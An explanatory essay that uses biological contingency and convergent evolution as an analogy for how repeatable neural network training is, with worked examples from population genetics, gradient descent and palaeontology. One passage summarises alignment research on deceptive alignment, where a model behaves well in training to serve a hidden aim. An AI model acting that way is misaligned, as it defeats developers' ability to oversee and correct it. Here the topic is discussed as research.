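# Contingency and Convergence in Biological Evolution as an Analogy for Neural Network Training

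## Selection, gradient descent and the question of repeatable outcomes

Natural selection changes populations over many generations, and training changes an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind systems such as ChatGPT, through many small adjustments. Both processes improve a score step by step, and chance affects which steps occur. Biologists call an outcome contingent if it depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise, and convergent if separate lineages arrive at similar outcomes independently. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the balance between contingency and convergence famous by imagining a second run of the history of life. AI researchers now ask a similar question: would another training run on the same objective produce a system with the same inner workings and goals?

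### How populations evolve

An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up. Its phenotype is the set of traits that develop from that make-up, such as shape, metabolism and behaviour. Fitness is a measure of reproductive success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006) sets out a basic model in which a genotype's fitness is the average number of successful sex cells that an organism with that genotype contributes to the next generation. For bacteria, which multiply by dividing, biologists usually compare how fast two strains grow in the same flask. Fitness is always relative to an environment, so a genotype that does well in one flask may do badly in another.

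Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reduce evolution to four basic processes. Mutation and recombination produce genetic variation, while natural selection and genetic drift determine what becomes of it. Natural selection is the only systematic process of the four, as the others are matters of chance.

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA. Mutations have physical causes, such as ultraviolet light striking the molecule. They are random only in the sense that whether a mutation occurs does not depend on whether it would benefit the organism, as Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Rate and Nature of Mutations* explains. They are also rare, with estimates for a given gene typically around one copy in a million per generation. Two populations that start out identical will therefore almost never receive the same mutations in the same order.

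Recombination mixes existing variants in new ways, as when a child inherits genes from both parents. Bacteria that multiply only by division lack this source of variety, so each lineage has to accumulate its mutations one after another.

Natural selection occurs when some variants out-reproduce others because they are better suited to the environment. The arithmetic is simple for organisms that carry one copy of each gene. Suppose that a fraction p of a population carries variant A, with fitness w_A, and the rest carry variant B, with fitness w_B. One generation later the fraction carrying A is

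p′ = p·w_A / (p·w_A + (1 − p)·w_B)

Each generation thus multiplies the ratio of A to B by w_A/w_B. If A has a 10 per cent advantage, it goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 96 generations. When every member of the population carries A, the variant has reached fixation. Nothing in this calculation is random, so the same starting fractions and fitnesses always give the same result.

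Real populations are finite, however, so they are subject to drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates drift with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person who draws a large handful will get roughly the proportions of colours in the urn, but the proportions in a small handful may be quite different. Drift resembles a series of such draws, one for each generation, while selection resembles a draw by someone who can see the balls and prefers a colour. Under selection, but not drift, heritable differences between organisms cause the differences in how many offspring they leave.

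Drift matters most when a variant is new. In a population of 500 animals, each with two copies of a gene, a new mutation that neither helps nor harms starts as one copy in a thousand, and its chance of becoming fixed is also one in a thousand. Even a clearly helpful mutation is more likely to disappear than to become fixed, because at first only a few organisms carry it, and they may die or fail to breed for reasons unrelated to it. Selection can spread only the helpful variants that get through this early stage.

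An observer who sees only the result may be unable to tell whether selection or chance produced it. The land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* has pink, brown or yellow shells with up to five bands, and different colours predominate in different places. In the 1950s biologists began a long debate over whether local conditions had favoured different colours or the populations had drifted apart by chance. Experimenters can partly avoid this difficulty by starting several populations from the same ancestor and keeping them in the same conditions. Any differences that then arise originate in chance, although selection may later enlarge or reduce them.

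Selection makes evolution more repeatable without making any particular outcome inevitable. A mutation's effect and its chance of spreading can depend on which mutations came before it, so an early accident may change the odds of everything that follows. Blount and colleagues therefore accept that evolution can take different paths and ask when those paths lead to meaningfully different outcomes.

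### How training changes a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes data through many simple, connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine what the network does. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), a language model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them through trillions of tiny changes as the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of text. The loss is a number that measures the network's error. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

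Gradient descent is the standard method for lowering the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The update moves every weight a short distance in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a network has a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The next step takes it to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Any other starting point would also lead to 3.

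That changes if the loss is (w² − 1)². This curve has two lowest points, at w = 1 and w = −1. With small steps, a run that starts at 0.1 ends at 1 and a run that starts at −0.1 ends at −1. Both runs finish with a loss of zero, but if someone later used the network for a task that depended on the sign of w, the two would give opposite results. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and we need experiments to find out whether their training looks more like the first curve or the second.

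The weights and the data fully determine each update. Chance enters through the random starting weights and the choice of data. Computing the gradient on the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so training uses a small random batch each time, a method called stochastic gradient descent. A number called the seed fixes the random choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and varied only the seeds that determine the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Every run took 143,000 steps, each using 1,024 sequences of text, or slightly more than two million tokens (words or pieces of words).

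The order of the batches can matter even when their contents do not change. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that updating on batch A and then batch B can leave the weights in a different place from updating on B and then A. Later training tends to erase this difference on a curve with a single lowest point, but on a more complicated curve the difference may lead the run to another solution. Most training software also keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, so each step depends partly on earlier ones. At a common setting, where the average retains 90 per cent of its previous value each step, a gradient loses half its influence after about seven steps; other running averages last for hundreds of steps. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small disturbances early in training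 reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, though the effect faded quickly as training went on.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Each PolyPythias run has 154 checkpoints, the first saved before any updates. Researchers can use checkpoints to watch a model develop, or return to an earlier state and train again from there with the data in a different order. To restart a run exactly, they need the optimizer's momentum and the position in the data as well as the weights. Even then, some computing operations do not give identical results every time.

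Many current systems also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's actions generate the data for later updates, so an early accident can influence what it learns later.

### Ending in the same place twice

Whether a process that improves a score step by step ends in the same place twice depends on what one compares. Two runs may reach the same score and still behave differently in new conditions, or behave alike while relying on different internal mechanisms. Even runs that match in both behavior and mechanism will almost certainly differ in their exact mutations or weights. People who disagree about whether evolution repeated itself in an experiment can therefore both be right if they are describing it at different levels.

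Overall performance is usually the easiest outcome to predict. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers can forecast a language model's final loss with reasonable accuracy before training, using its size and computing budget. Researchers have had some success predicting scores on particular tests, but no comparable forecast exists for most of what people want to know about a model, including its biases and safety. Likewise, populations that have evolved to similar fitness in one environment commonly differ more when experimenters move them to another.

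Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, she puts stochastic gradient descent in evolution's place. Her reason is that a structure that looks essential in a finished model may be vestigial, left over from early training and no longer helpful. In some image classifiers, for example, individual units respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such units from forming, even though they might seem necessary.

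The question is more pressing for people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because more than one motive can produce good behaviour in training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, note that a system might value reward for its own sake, follow a patchwork of habits suited to particular contexts, or pursue some almost arbitrary long-term goal, and that any of these could lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that motives which look the same in training can lead to radically different results in use. The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other aim of its own, so observing its behaviour in training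 would not reveal the deception.

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gives an example in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and then has to classify the same shapes with the colours swapped. Classifying by colour and classifying by shape both work perfectly in training, but in Hubinger's account the network always goes by colour. The result is repeatable, even if the developer wanted the network to classify by shape.

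The AI version of the question is usually called path dependence, a name Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger gave it. They define it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training, and they are especially interested in how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on. They describe two extreme cases.

If training is highly path dependent, what a network happens to learn early shapes everything it learns later. Internal mechanisms that form early survive to the end of training, and they vary from run to run. Predicting a model's goals would therefore require following the order in which it acquired its abilities. Inspecting the model halfway through training would be very useful, because any goals found then would probably persist, and a well-timed intervention could have a lasting effect. A laboratory could not assume that its model would be trustworthy just because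 another laboratory had trained a trustworthy one in nearly the same way.

If path dependence is low, similar training runs end in much the same solution regardless of what happened early on. One could then predict a model's goals from the data and a general account of inductive bias, such as that training finds the simplest solution that fits. A finished model would also be good evidence about the next one. Inspecting a model halfway through training would be less reliable, because the network might replace its early mechanisms wholesale late in training. Any reassuring properties that depended on those mechanisms would then be lost, and early corrections might disappear in the same way.

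Hebbar and Hubinger did not take a position on whether high or low path dependence is closer to the truth. They divided path dependence into eight narrower properties, including variation between runs and the survival of early mechanisms, and asked others to test them. They suspected that the eight properties are correlated but said they had no proof. In the talk, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but took both possibilities seriously. Hubinger also allowed for mixtures, including one in which an early checkpoint and a sister run would both predict the final model well, and agreed with a reader who doubted that a single answer would hold for all training methods. If the answer does vary by method, developers can influence it by choosing a method partly for how repeatable its results are.

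## What it means to replay evolution: two senses of contingency

To find out whether a result depends on the details of history, one must first decide which details may change. Biologists and philosophers have argued over that choice since Stephen Jay Gould published *Wonderful Life* in 1989. Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life to a past moment, erasing everything that followed, and letting it run again. He called this replaying life's tape. He had used the image in print as early as 1976, according to Hopster's *Evolutionary chance and contingency* (2017).

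Gould expected each replay to follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris instead expects natural selection to produce the same solutions repeatedly, whatever accidents occur, as Zachary Blount explains in American Scientist (2017).

### The fossils behind the thought experiment

Gould's main evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation that preserves sea animals from the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago. Many of them, such as the five-eyed *Opabinia*, look unlike any living animal. Only a few of these forms survived the extinctions that followed. *Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty, 2006) sets out two possible explanations. If the survivors were much better adapted than the rest, the same animals would survive in every replay. If the animals were equally well adapted in different ways, survival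 was closer to a lottery, and a replay would have produced different survivors. Gould thought it was a lottery. He regarded one survivor, *Pikaia*, as the first known member of the chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates, so if chance had eliminated it, there might have been no fish, birds or people.

Wong (2021) points out in *This View of Contingent Life* that Gould's argument rests on two premises: Cambrian animals had an enormous variety of body plans, and which of them survived was a matter of chance. Palaeontologists have challenged the first premise. When they reclassified the fossils by ancestry, many of the strangest animals turned out to be early relatives of groups that still exist. Wong also notes in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability* (2020) that new fossils from China and Greenland and better measurements of body shape point to less variety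 than Gould supposed. A different set of survivors might therefore have led to a less alien world than he imagined.

The claim about chance has a more basic problem, because Wong finds no explicit argument for it in Gould's writing. If chance played no role, the variety would hardly matter, since the best-adapted animals would win each replay however many competitors they had. Wong tries to repair the argument by appealing to mass extinctions. For example, an asteroid may strike or miss, and the species that survive an impact may not be the ones that were doing best before it.

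Gould also used contingency to argue that natural selection within populations cannot by itself explain the broad pattern of life's history. McConwell and Currie reply in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* that selection can itself produce contingent outcomes, since it works on whatever variation a population happens to have. Gould would therefore have to show both that life could have turned out otherwise and that this contingency came from something outside ordinary selection. Mass extinctions are a plausible source.

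### Identical starts and altered starts

Gould described replaying the tape of life in two ways. In some passages of *Wonderful Life*, the tape runs again "from an identical starting point". In others, Gould changes something first: "Alter any early event, ever so slightly", and evolution takes a completely different course. Beatty saw that these versions involve different ideas of contingency.

Beatty associates replays from identical starting conditions with what he calls the unpredictability sense of contingency. Indistinguishable organisms in indistinguishable environments can evolve differently, so the starting conditions do not guarantee the outcome. Replays from altered starting conditions illustrate the causal-dependence sense, in which changing some earlier state would have changed the outcome.

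Gould thought that evolution's outcomes depend causally on its starting point. A marble in a bowl lacks this dependence because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim, so its final position doesn't show where it started. Whales and fish both lack legs because they live in water, but whales still have the remnants of a pelvis because they descend from four-legged animals. Selection could work only on the variations that those ancestors supplied.

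The two senses are compatible, and Beatty combines them by saying that in a contingent history, earlier states are necessary but not sufficient for the outcome. Whales could not have had a vestigial pelvis without four-legged ancestors, but many four-legged animals had descendants that never returned to the sea.

Scholars still disagree about which replay Gould had in mind. Blount and colleagues think several passages favour altered starts. Beatty defends identical starts in a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, and quotes Gould's statement that the "key experiment" begins with the Burgess animals intact. He also argues, independently of Gould's wording, that removing *Pikaia* and then running the tape would show what its survival led to, but only repeated runs from before the extinction would show whether it survived by luck.

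Wong makes a related criticism of causal dependence. An outcome can depend heavily on an earlier event and still be almost inevitable, if that event was itself almost certain to happen. For example, a marble released into a bowl with two hollows, one on the left and one on the right, settles in the hollow on the side where it was released. If a right-handed person always releases it on the right, it ends up in the same place nearly every time. Replays would hardly ever differ, even though the result is sensitive to where the marble starts.

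Evolution can produce different results from the same start if "the same" covers only what the experimenter controls. Two flasks of bacteria can match in such respects as their environment and mix of traits while their molecules are in different positions, so that copying errors occur in different genes in each. The outcome may then be unpredictable relative to the facts that the flasks share. McConwell and Currie deny that this kind of unpredictability requires events without causes, and they also deny that it is just human ignorance.

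### Path dependence

Beatty noticed that chance mutations can connect the two senses. Two populations that descend from one clone may acquire different mutations, so later evolution starts from a different point in each. The philosopher Eric Cyr Desjardins (2009) developed a general account along these lines in *Historicity in biology*. For Desjardins, the most basic property of a historical process is that it can retain information from the past. A process can do this only if it has more than one possible outcome and the outcome depends on what came before, and the marble in the single bowl meets neither condition.

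Desjardins later gave three conditions for path dependence, summarised by Hopster: several paths must lead from the same initial state, more than one outcome must be possible, and at least one path must affect the outcome. *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency* (Ereshefsky 2014) contrasts this with simple dependence on initial conditions. For example, a person's chance of dying from radiation exposure at Chernobyl depends largely on the dose received there. In a path-dependent process, later events and their order also change the odds.

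Suppose that a population acquires either mutation A or mutation B first, each with probability 0.5. If A comes first, the population later evolves some trait with probability 0.9, and if B comes first, with probability 0.1. The overall chance of the trait is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the later probability is instead 0.5 whichever mutation comes first, half of all replays from the beginning would still produce the trait, but the early mutation would no longer affect its chances. By Desjardins's conditions, the process is path dependent only when the early mutation changes those chances.

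Blount and colleagues adopt this account and conclude that Gould's two notions are "facets of the same thing". A different starting point changes evolution's path at the beginning, while chance events in a replay from the same starting point change it later.

Some economists use "path dependence" more loosely, for any process in which past events change the odds of what happens next. Wong points out that such a process may still reach the same end every time, because paths that diverge early can later rejoin.

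### Putting a number on contingency

Wong prefers to define contingency by probability alone. An outcome is contingent if its probability, across a stated range of replays, is more than 0 and less than 1, and the lower the probability, the more contingent the outcome. The range must be stated because the same outcome can be unlikely from one starting point and likely from a later one. In one of Wong's examples, an outcome requires event A, which has a probability of 0.4, then event B, which follows A with probability 0.3, and then a last step with probability 0.6. If there is no other route, the outcome's probability from the beginning is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072, or about one replay in fourteen. It rises to 0.18 if the replays start just after A, and to 0.6 if they start just after B.

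In *Sources of evolutionary contingency* (2020), Wong proposes Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory, to assess how strongly something such as mutation or drift contributes to contingency. For a trait that appears with probability p and is otherwise absent, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that always or never happens has an entropy of zero. If a trait appears in 6 of 12 replicate populations, the observed frequency gives 1 bit. If it appears in 1 of 12, the terms for presence and absence are 0.299 and 0.115, which add up to 0.41 bits.

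Entropy and probability thus rank these cases in opposite ways, because entropy measures how uncertain the result of a replay is, whereas probability measures how likely one particular result is. By Wong's probability measure, the trait found in one population is the more contingent of the two. Its entropy is lower because a guess that any given population lacks the trait would usually be right. A trait found in 11 of 12 populations has the same entropy, 0.41 bits.

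On either measure, chance mutation may contribute less than one might expect. *A Study of Evolutionary Contingency* classes random mutation as a weak source of contingency because chemistry often favours some mutations over others, and treats mass extinctions and some forms of drift as much better examples. The measurements can also be imprecise. With one success in twelve, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying probability runs from about 0.2 to 38 per cent, which corresponds to entropies from about 0.02 to 0.96 bits.

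A larger experiment would narrow that range, but entropy alone would still not distinguish a rare accident from dependence on earlier steps. The trait may have required a single rare mutation, with the same 1-in-12 chance of appearing in every population. Or it may have required an enabling mutation that occurs in one population in six, after which the trait appears half the time. Both explanations give a frequency of 1/12 (1/6 × 1/2 in the second case) and therefore an entropy of 0.41 bits.

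An experimenter who has kept living samples can distinguish between these explanations by reviving ancestors of the successful population from different times and letting many copies of each evolve again for the same length of time. If the trait needed only one rare mutation, about one copy in twelve should evolve it, whichever ancestor the copies came from. If the trait needed the enabling mutation, the success rate should jump to about one in two among copies of ancestors that already had that mutation.

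Entropy is more useful once the experimenter knows about the early event. If the trait needs the enabling mutation, learning whether a population has that mutation reduces the average uncertainty about the trait from 0.41 bits to 0.17. This reduction is one way to measure the information the process has, in Desjardins's terms, retained from its past. If the trait were a one-step accident, knowing about earlier mutations would not reduce the uncertainty.

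### What counts as the same outcome

All these calculations assume that an observer can tell whether two replays had the same outcome. Whether they did depends on the level of description, meaning what the observer compares between runs.

| Level of description | In evolution | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Fitness in the environment where the population evolved | Loss on the training objective |
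| Behaviour in new conditions | Growth or survival in a different environment | Off-distribution behaviour, meaning responses to inputs unlike the training data |
| Internal mechanism | The genes and biochemical processes behind a trait | The computation that produces an answer |
| Exact make-up | Individual mutations | Individual weights |

Wong describes Darwin's study of British orchids, which shows how much the level of description can matter. The orchids lived in what Darwin took to be the same environment, and all used insects to carry their pollen. Some lured an insect close and discreetly attached pollen sacs to it, while others shot the sacs at the insect when it set off a trigger. An observer who looked only at how the orchids reproduce could conclude that they all arrived at the same solution, but would find several different solutions in the structure of their flowers.

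Blount and colleagues find that replicate populations in laboratory evolution consistently diverge least in overall fitness, more in the underlying traits, and most in their genetic changes. Populations may repeatedly change the same gene, but through different mutations. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, likewise finds repeatability in traits and in the genes behind them, even though individual mutations are unpredictable.

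The same twelve populations can therefore have different entropies, depending on what is compared. If all of them evolve larger cells, the entropy for that trait is zero. If no two have exactly the same set of mutations, the entropy for mutations is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, the maximum for twelve populations.

Some of this pattern follows from logic, because runs that match in every detail must also match in score, while many different genotypes or sets of weights can give the same score. We therefore learn more from testing whether two networks with different weights behave alike on unfamiliar inputs than from finding that their weights differ.

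### Replaying a training run

Training is easier to replay than evolution because researchers can control most of the randomness in software. A replay has to change something to be informative, and the possible changes correspond roughly to the versions of Gould's experiment.

Training networks from the same initial weights, with the data in a different order each time, is the closest analogue to replaying evolution from an identical start. The networks have the same objective, and the order of the batches is similar to the order of mutations. If the trained networks differ at the chosen level of description, the starting state did not determine the outcome.

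Researchers can also branch several runs from a saved checkpoint, much as biologists revive frozen ancestors. If runs branched from a late checkpoint agree far more often than runs branched from an early one, something that happened in training between the two checkpoints may have settled the outcome. But every branch needs the same amount of further training, because a run with few steps left has little time to diverge.

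New starting weights are harder to classify. If the starting point means the weights, drawing new ones alters the start and tests causal dependence. But developers normally draw the weights at random, so if the starting point means the recipe (the network's design, data, objective and settings), drawing new weights is a chance event in an identical replay. Both descriptions are reasonable as long as the researcher says which one applies. Either way, the change is large, because two random draws of millions of weights have almost nothing in common. Tiny disturbances to otherwise identical runs, like those that Kwok and colleagues introduced early in training, are closer to Gould's small alteration.

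A researcher can also make a small change to the recipe, such as raising the learning rate slightly or removing a few documents from the data. This also alters the start, but the change may continue to act throughout training. New data or a new objective changes what lowers the loss, like moving the bacteria to a different broth. The result may then differ because the task has changed, even if early accidents have no lasting effect.

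Still, changing the recipe is the closest of these replays to what happens when a second laboratory trains a similar model or a developer trains the next version of its own. Like the right-handed person with the marble, developers who all use one recipe may get the same result every time even if it depends strongly on something they never vary. Agreement among ten seeds is therefore weak evidence about what a slightly different recipe would produce.

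## Convergent evolution and how much it proves

Nobody can rerun the history of life, but many lineages have faced the same problem in different places or at different times, and their histories can serve as rough replays. Convergence among them is the main evidence for the view that evolution would turn out much the same a second time.

### Many routes, few destinations

Conway Morris and Gould agree that accidents alter a lineage's path but disagree about whether different paths lead to different outcomes. Conway Morris (2010) argues in *Evolution* that evolution has "surprisingly few choices". Blount and colleagues quote an earlier version of the claim, that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited".

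Every organism has to obtain energy and sense its surroundings under the same laws of physics. If only a few designs do a job well, selection will push very different lineages towards them. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* recounts Conway Morris's comparison of evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean.

Eyes are the standard example. Humans and octopuses both have camera-type eyes, in which a lens focuses light onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells. Their last common ancestor was probably a small marine worm without such eyes. The two eyes differ in ways that show their separate origins. In a human eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the light-sensitive sheet and leave through a gap in it, which creates a blind spot. In an octopus eye, the fibres run behind the sheet, so there is no blind spot. Image-forming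 eyes of all kinds have evolved perhaps 40 times, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025). Even some single-celled plankton, the warnowiids, have a camera-type eye.

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs all have a smooth, tapering shape with stiff fins and a powerful tail. Dolphins descend from land mammals and ichthyosaurs from land reptiles, so neither group inherited this shape from fish. A tapering body reduces the water's resistance to a fast swimmer. Ancestry still shows in the tail, which sharks sweep from side to side and dolphins beat up and down, much as a running mammal flexes its back.

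In the Caribbean, whole sets of species have converged. WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* describes how small lizards called anoles separately evolved leg and tail lengths that suit particular habitats. On several islands, species that live on broad tree trunks have long legs, which are good for running, while species that live on twigs have short legs, which are better for gripping. Experimental evidence supports this connection, since lizards evolved shorter limbs when researchers forced them to use narrow perches.

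Conway Morris extends the argument to the largest changes in life's history. Sponges have no nerves, but they make many of the proteins that other animals use where nerve cells meet. Plants make acetylcholine, which carries signals between nerve cells in animals. Because so many of the parts already existed, Conway Morris thinks the nervous system was much more likely to evolve than it seems, and he calls "something very like a human" an evolutionary inevitability.

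### One niche, two anatomies

Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both feed on grubs that they dig out of wood. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and extracts the grub with a long, bristly tongue. An aye-aye gnaws through the wood with chisel-like teeth and pulls the grub out with a long, flexible finger. The difference comes from their ancestry, since birds have no teeth or hands and primates have no beaks. Blount and colleagues therefore count the pair as divergent, even though they occupy the same niche, or ecological role.

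A defender of Conway Morris could answer that the role converged, even if the anatomy did not. Someone who predicted that forests full of grubs would produce an animal able to extract them would be right in both cases, but someone who predicted a beak would be right in only one.

Many famous examples of convergence depend on how loosely the trait is described. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but their wings differ in structure and in how they generate lift. Counting all wings gives more independent origins than counting only feathered wings, and a loose enough description can make almost any trait look convergent. A loose description also makes predictions less informative, because predicting that something would fly if evolution were replayed is a much weaker claim than predicting that birds would.

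The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij expects a replay of evolution to have a similar plot with a different cast and different timing, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. This claim is weak but still worth making, because it would fail if, for instance, a second Earth had no seeds or mineralized bones. But it is compatible with much of what Gould believed, since his best-known example was the absence of our own species.

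New Zealand shows how differently a region's animals can evolve. The islands had no native land mammals apart from bats, and their animals came to include giant flightless moas, flightless parrots and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground. Blount and colleagues offer this example in reply to people who expect life on Earth-like planets to look familiar. They also quote a description of the bat as its family's "attempt to make a mouse". A believer in convergence could accept that description, since the bat took up something like a mouse's way of life, though with a bat's body.

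### What a count of origins can show

Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivorans, the group that includes cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals. Blount and colleagues ask how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never evolved sabre teeth. Biologists rarely know. Five origins among six suitable lineages would mean that the trait was very likely to evolve in any one of them, while five among 500 would be a success rate of 1 per cent.

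The missing number matters less if the question is whether the trait would evolve somewhere. When each of n lineages independently has a probability p of evolving a trait, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 500 lineages has a 1 per cent chance of evolving a trait, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.3 per cent. A trait can therefore be unlikely in any given lineage and still be almost certain to appear in a replay. This is probably the best defence of Conway Morris against the objection, but it assumes that the lineages are independent and that the replay contains about as many suitable lineages as our own history did.

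A count of independent origins is also stronger evidence of selection when the origins are linked to a particular environment. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, report at least 61 origins of C4 photosynthesis and at least 66 of a second variant called CAM. Both reduce the water a plant loses while taking in carbon dioxide, and nearly all the lineages that evolved them now live in dry or fairly dry regions. That pattern is hard to explain without selection, but it doesn't show how many lineages in dry regions never evolved either variant.

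### Shared ancestors

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Two lineages may evolve the same trait because they inherited the same genes and the same way of building a body, which made the trait easy to produce. Both outcomes then depend partly on one earlier event, so counting them as separate tests exaggerates the evidence.

Biologists have long tried to capture this difference by distinguishing parallel evolution from convergence. Scossa and colleagues trace the terms to late nineteenth-century studies of mammals, which used "parallelism" for similarities between close relatives and "convergence" for those between distant ones. Gould instead proposed calling similar traits parallel if the developmental processes that generate them come from a common ancestor, and convergent if they do not.

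Neither rule divides the cases cleanly. The same change in one protein affected colour in both beach mice and mammoths, which are only distantly related, while populations of a single species sometimes evolve the same trait through different genes. It is also unclear how much has to match under Gould's test, since two lineages might share a biochemical pathway, a gene or an exact mutation. Scossa and colleagues conclude that the cases form a continuum and use "convergence" for all of them.

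Blount and colleagues find that closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distantly related ones do. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* describes a survey by Conte and colleagues in which repeated evolution through the same genetic processes was less common the longer ago the lineages had separated. Close relatives also tend to live in similar ways, so shared genes may not explain the whole trend.

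Conway Morris can reply with examples in which shared ancestry explains very little. Insect smell receptors cross the cell membrane seven times, as vertebrate ones do, but they have a separate origin. The camera-type eye of a warnowiid fits inside a single cell, so it cannot have developed the way an animal's eye does. Human and octopus eyes are less independent than they first appear, because both animals inherited light-sensitive proteins and some of the genes that control eye development from a common ancestor. They evolved the lens and the rest of the camera structure separately.

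Such distant cases are the best evidence that physics limits the options. The anoles are better evidence that one kind of lizard, given the same range of perches, will tend to evolve the same range of bodies. They are much weaker evidence about what would have evolved if there had been no lizards.

### Traits that arose once

Sceptics have their own list, of forms that have evolved only once. Blount and colleagues include elephants, chameleons, octopuses, kiwis, the platypus and the two-leaved desert plant *Welwitschia*. But Jonathan Losos, one of the three authors, told WashU that it is "not useful just to keep adding to the two lists".

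A single origin does not show that a trait was unlikely to evolve. An essay in Nautilus suggests that other species may not have lived in the same conditions. Or the first species to evolve the trait may have filled the niche so completely that later arrivals could not establish themselves, which ecologists call a priority effect.

Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, examine a trait that evolved exactly twice, the ability to use light for energy. Plants, algae and some bacteria use chlorophyll or closely related pigments, while many other microbes use retinal, a pigment attached to one small protein. The researchers modelled how much energy each system produces at different light levels for a given amount of protein. Chlorophyll systems produced more energy in dim light and retinal systems produced more in bright light.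 The switch came at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, roughly a tenth of full sunlight.

Together, the two systems make it hard for a third to become established. A new one would be crude at first, so an existing competitor would outperform it before selection could improve it. The second system presumably faced the same difficulty. To explain how it got started, Burnetti and colleagues suggest that retinal came first and that early chlorophyll users survived because they could also use light to turn carbon dioxide into living matter, which retinal systems cannot do. The model shows how an easy innovation could look rare, but it cannot show whether a third system ever began to evolve.

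Suppose that 100 lineages could each evolve some trait. If the trait is hard to evolve, with a probability of 0.001 per lineage, and it appears at all, it will appear exactly once about 95 per cent of the time. If it is easy, with a probability of 0.1, it will appear exactly once only about 0.03 per cent of the time. A single origin would then be strong evidence that the trait was hard to evolve. But if the first lineage to evolve the trait always prevents the others from doing so, any trait that appears at all will appear exactly once, and we cannot infer from a single origin whether it was hard or easy.

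Extinction can also hide earlier or later origins of an innovation. In a 2006 study, Vermeij compared 23 innovations that biologists considered unique, including feathers, sex and the genetic code, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old, though human language was an exception. Vermeij also looked at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as the labral tooth, a projection on the shell that some marine snails use to attack prey. Mills and colleagues report that between 50 and 75 per cent of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. Groups that small could easily die out and leave no trace. After a billion years, an innovation that had evolved several times would then seem to have evolved only once, in the one large group that survived.

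Mills and colleagues illustrate the point with chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. Chloroplasts descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Researchers later found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures from a different bacterial lineage, only 90 to 140 million years ago. There are three known species of photosynthetic *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoeba had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that photosynthetic structures had originated separately in it.

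Vermeij concluded that most important innovations would evolve again if the history of life were replayed. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that we should not assume an innovation was improbable because it seems to have arisen only once. The great age of these innovations fits the idea that evidence of other origins has been lost, but those on which nearly all later life depends, such as the genetic code, had to come early however likely they were to evolve. Vermeij explains the single code by proposing that early organisms swapped genes freely, so a rival code that appeared later could not have spread. This may explain why we see only one code, but it doesn't show that the first was likely to arise.

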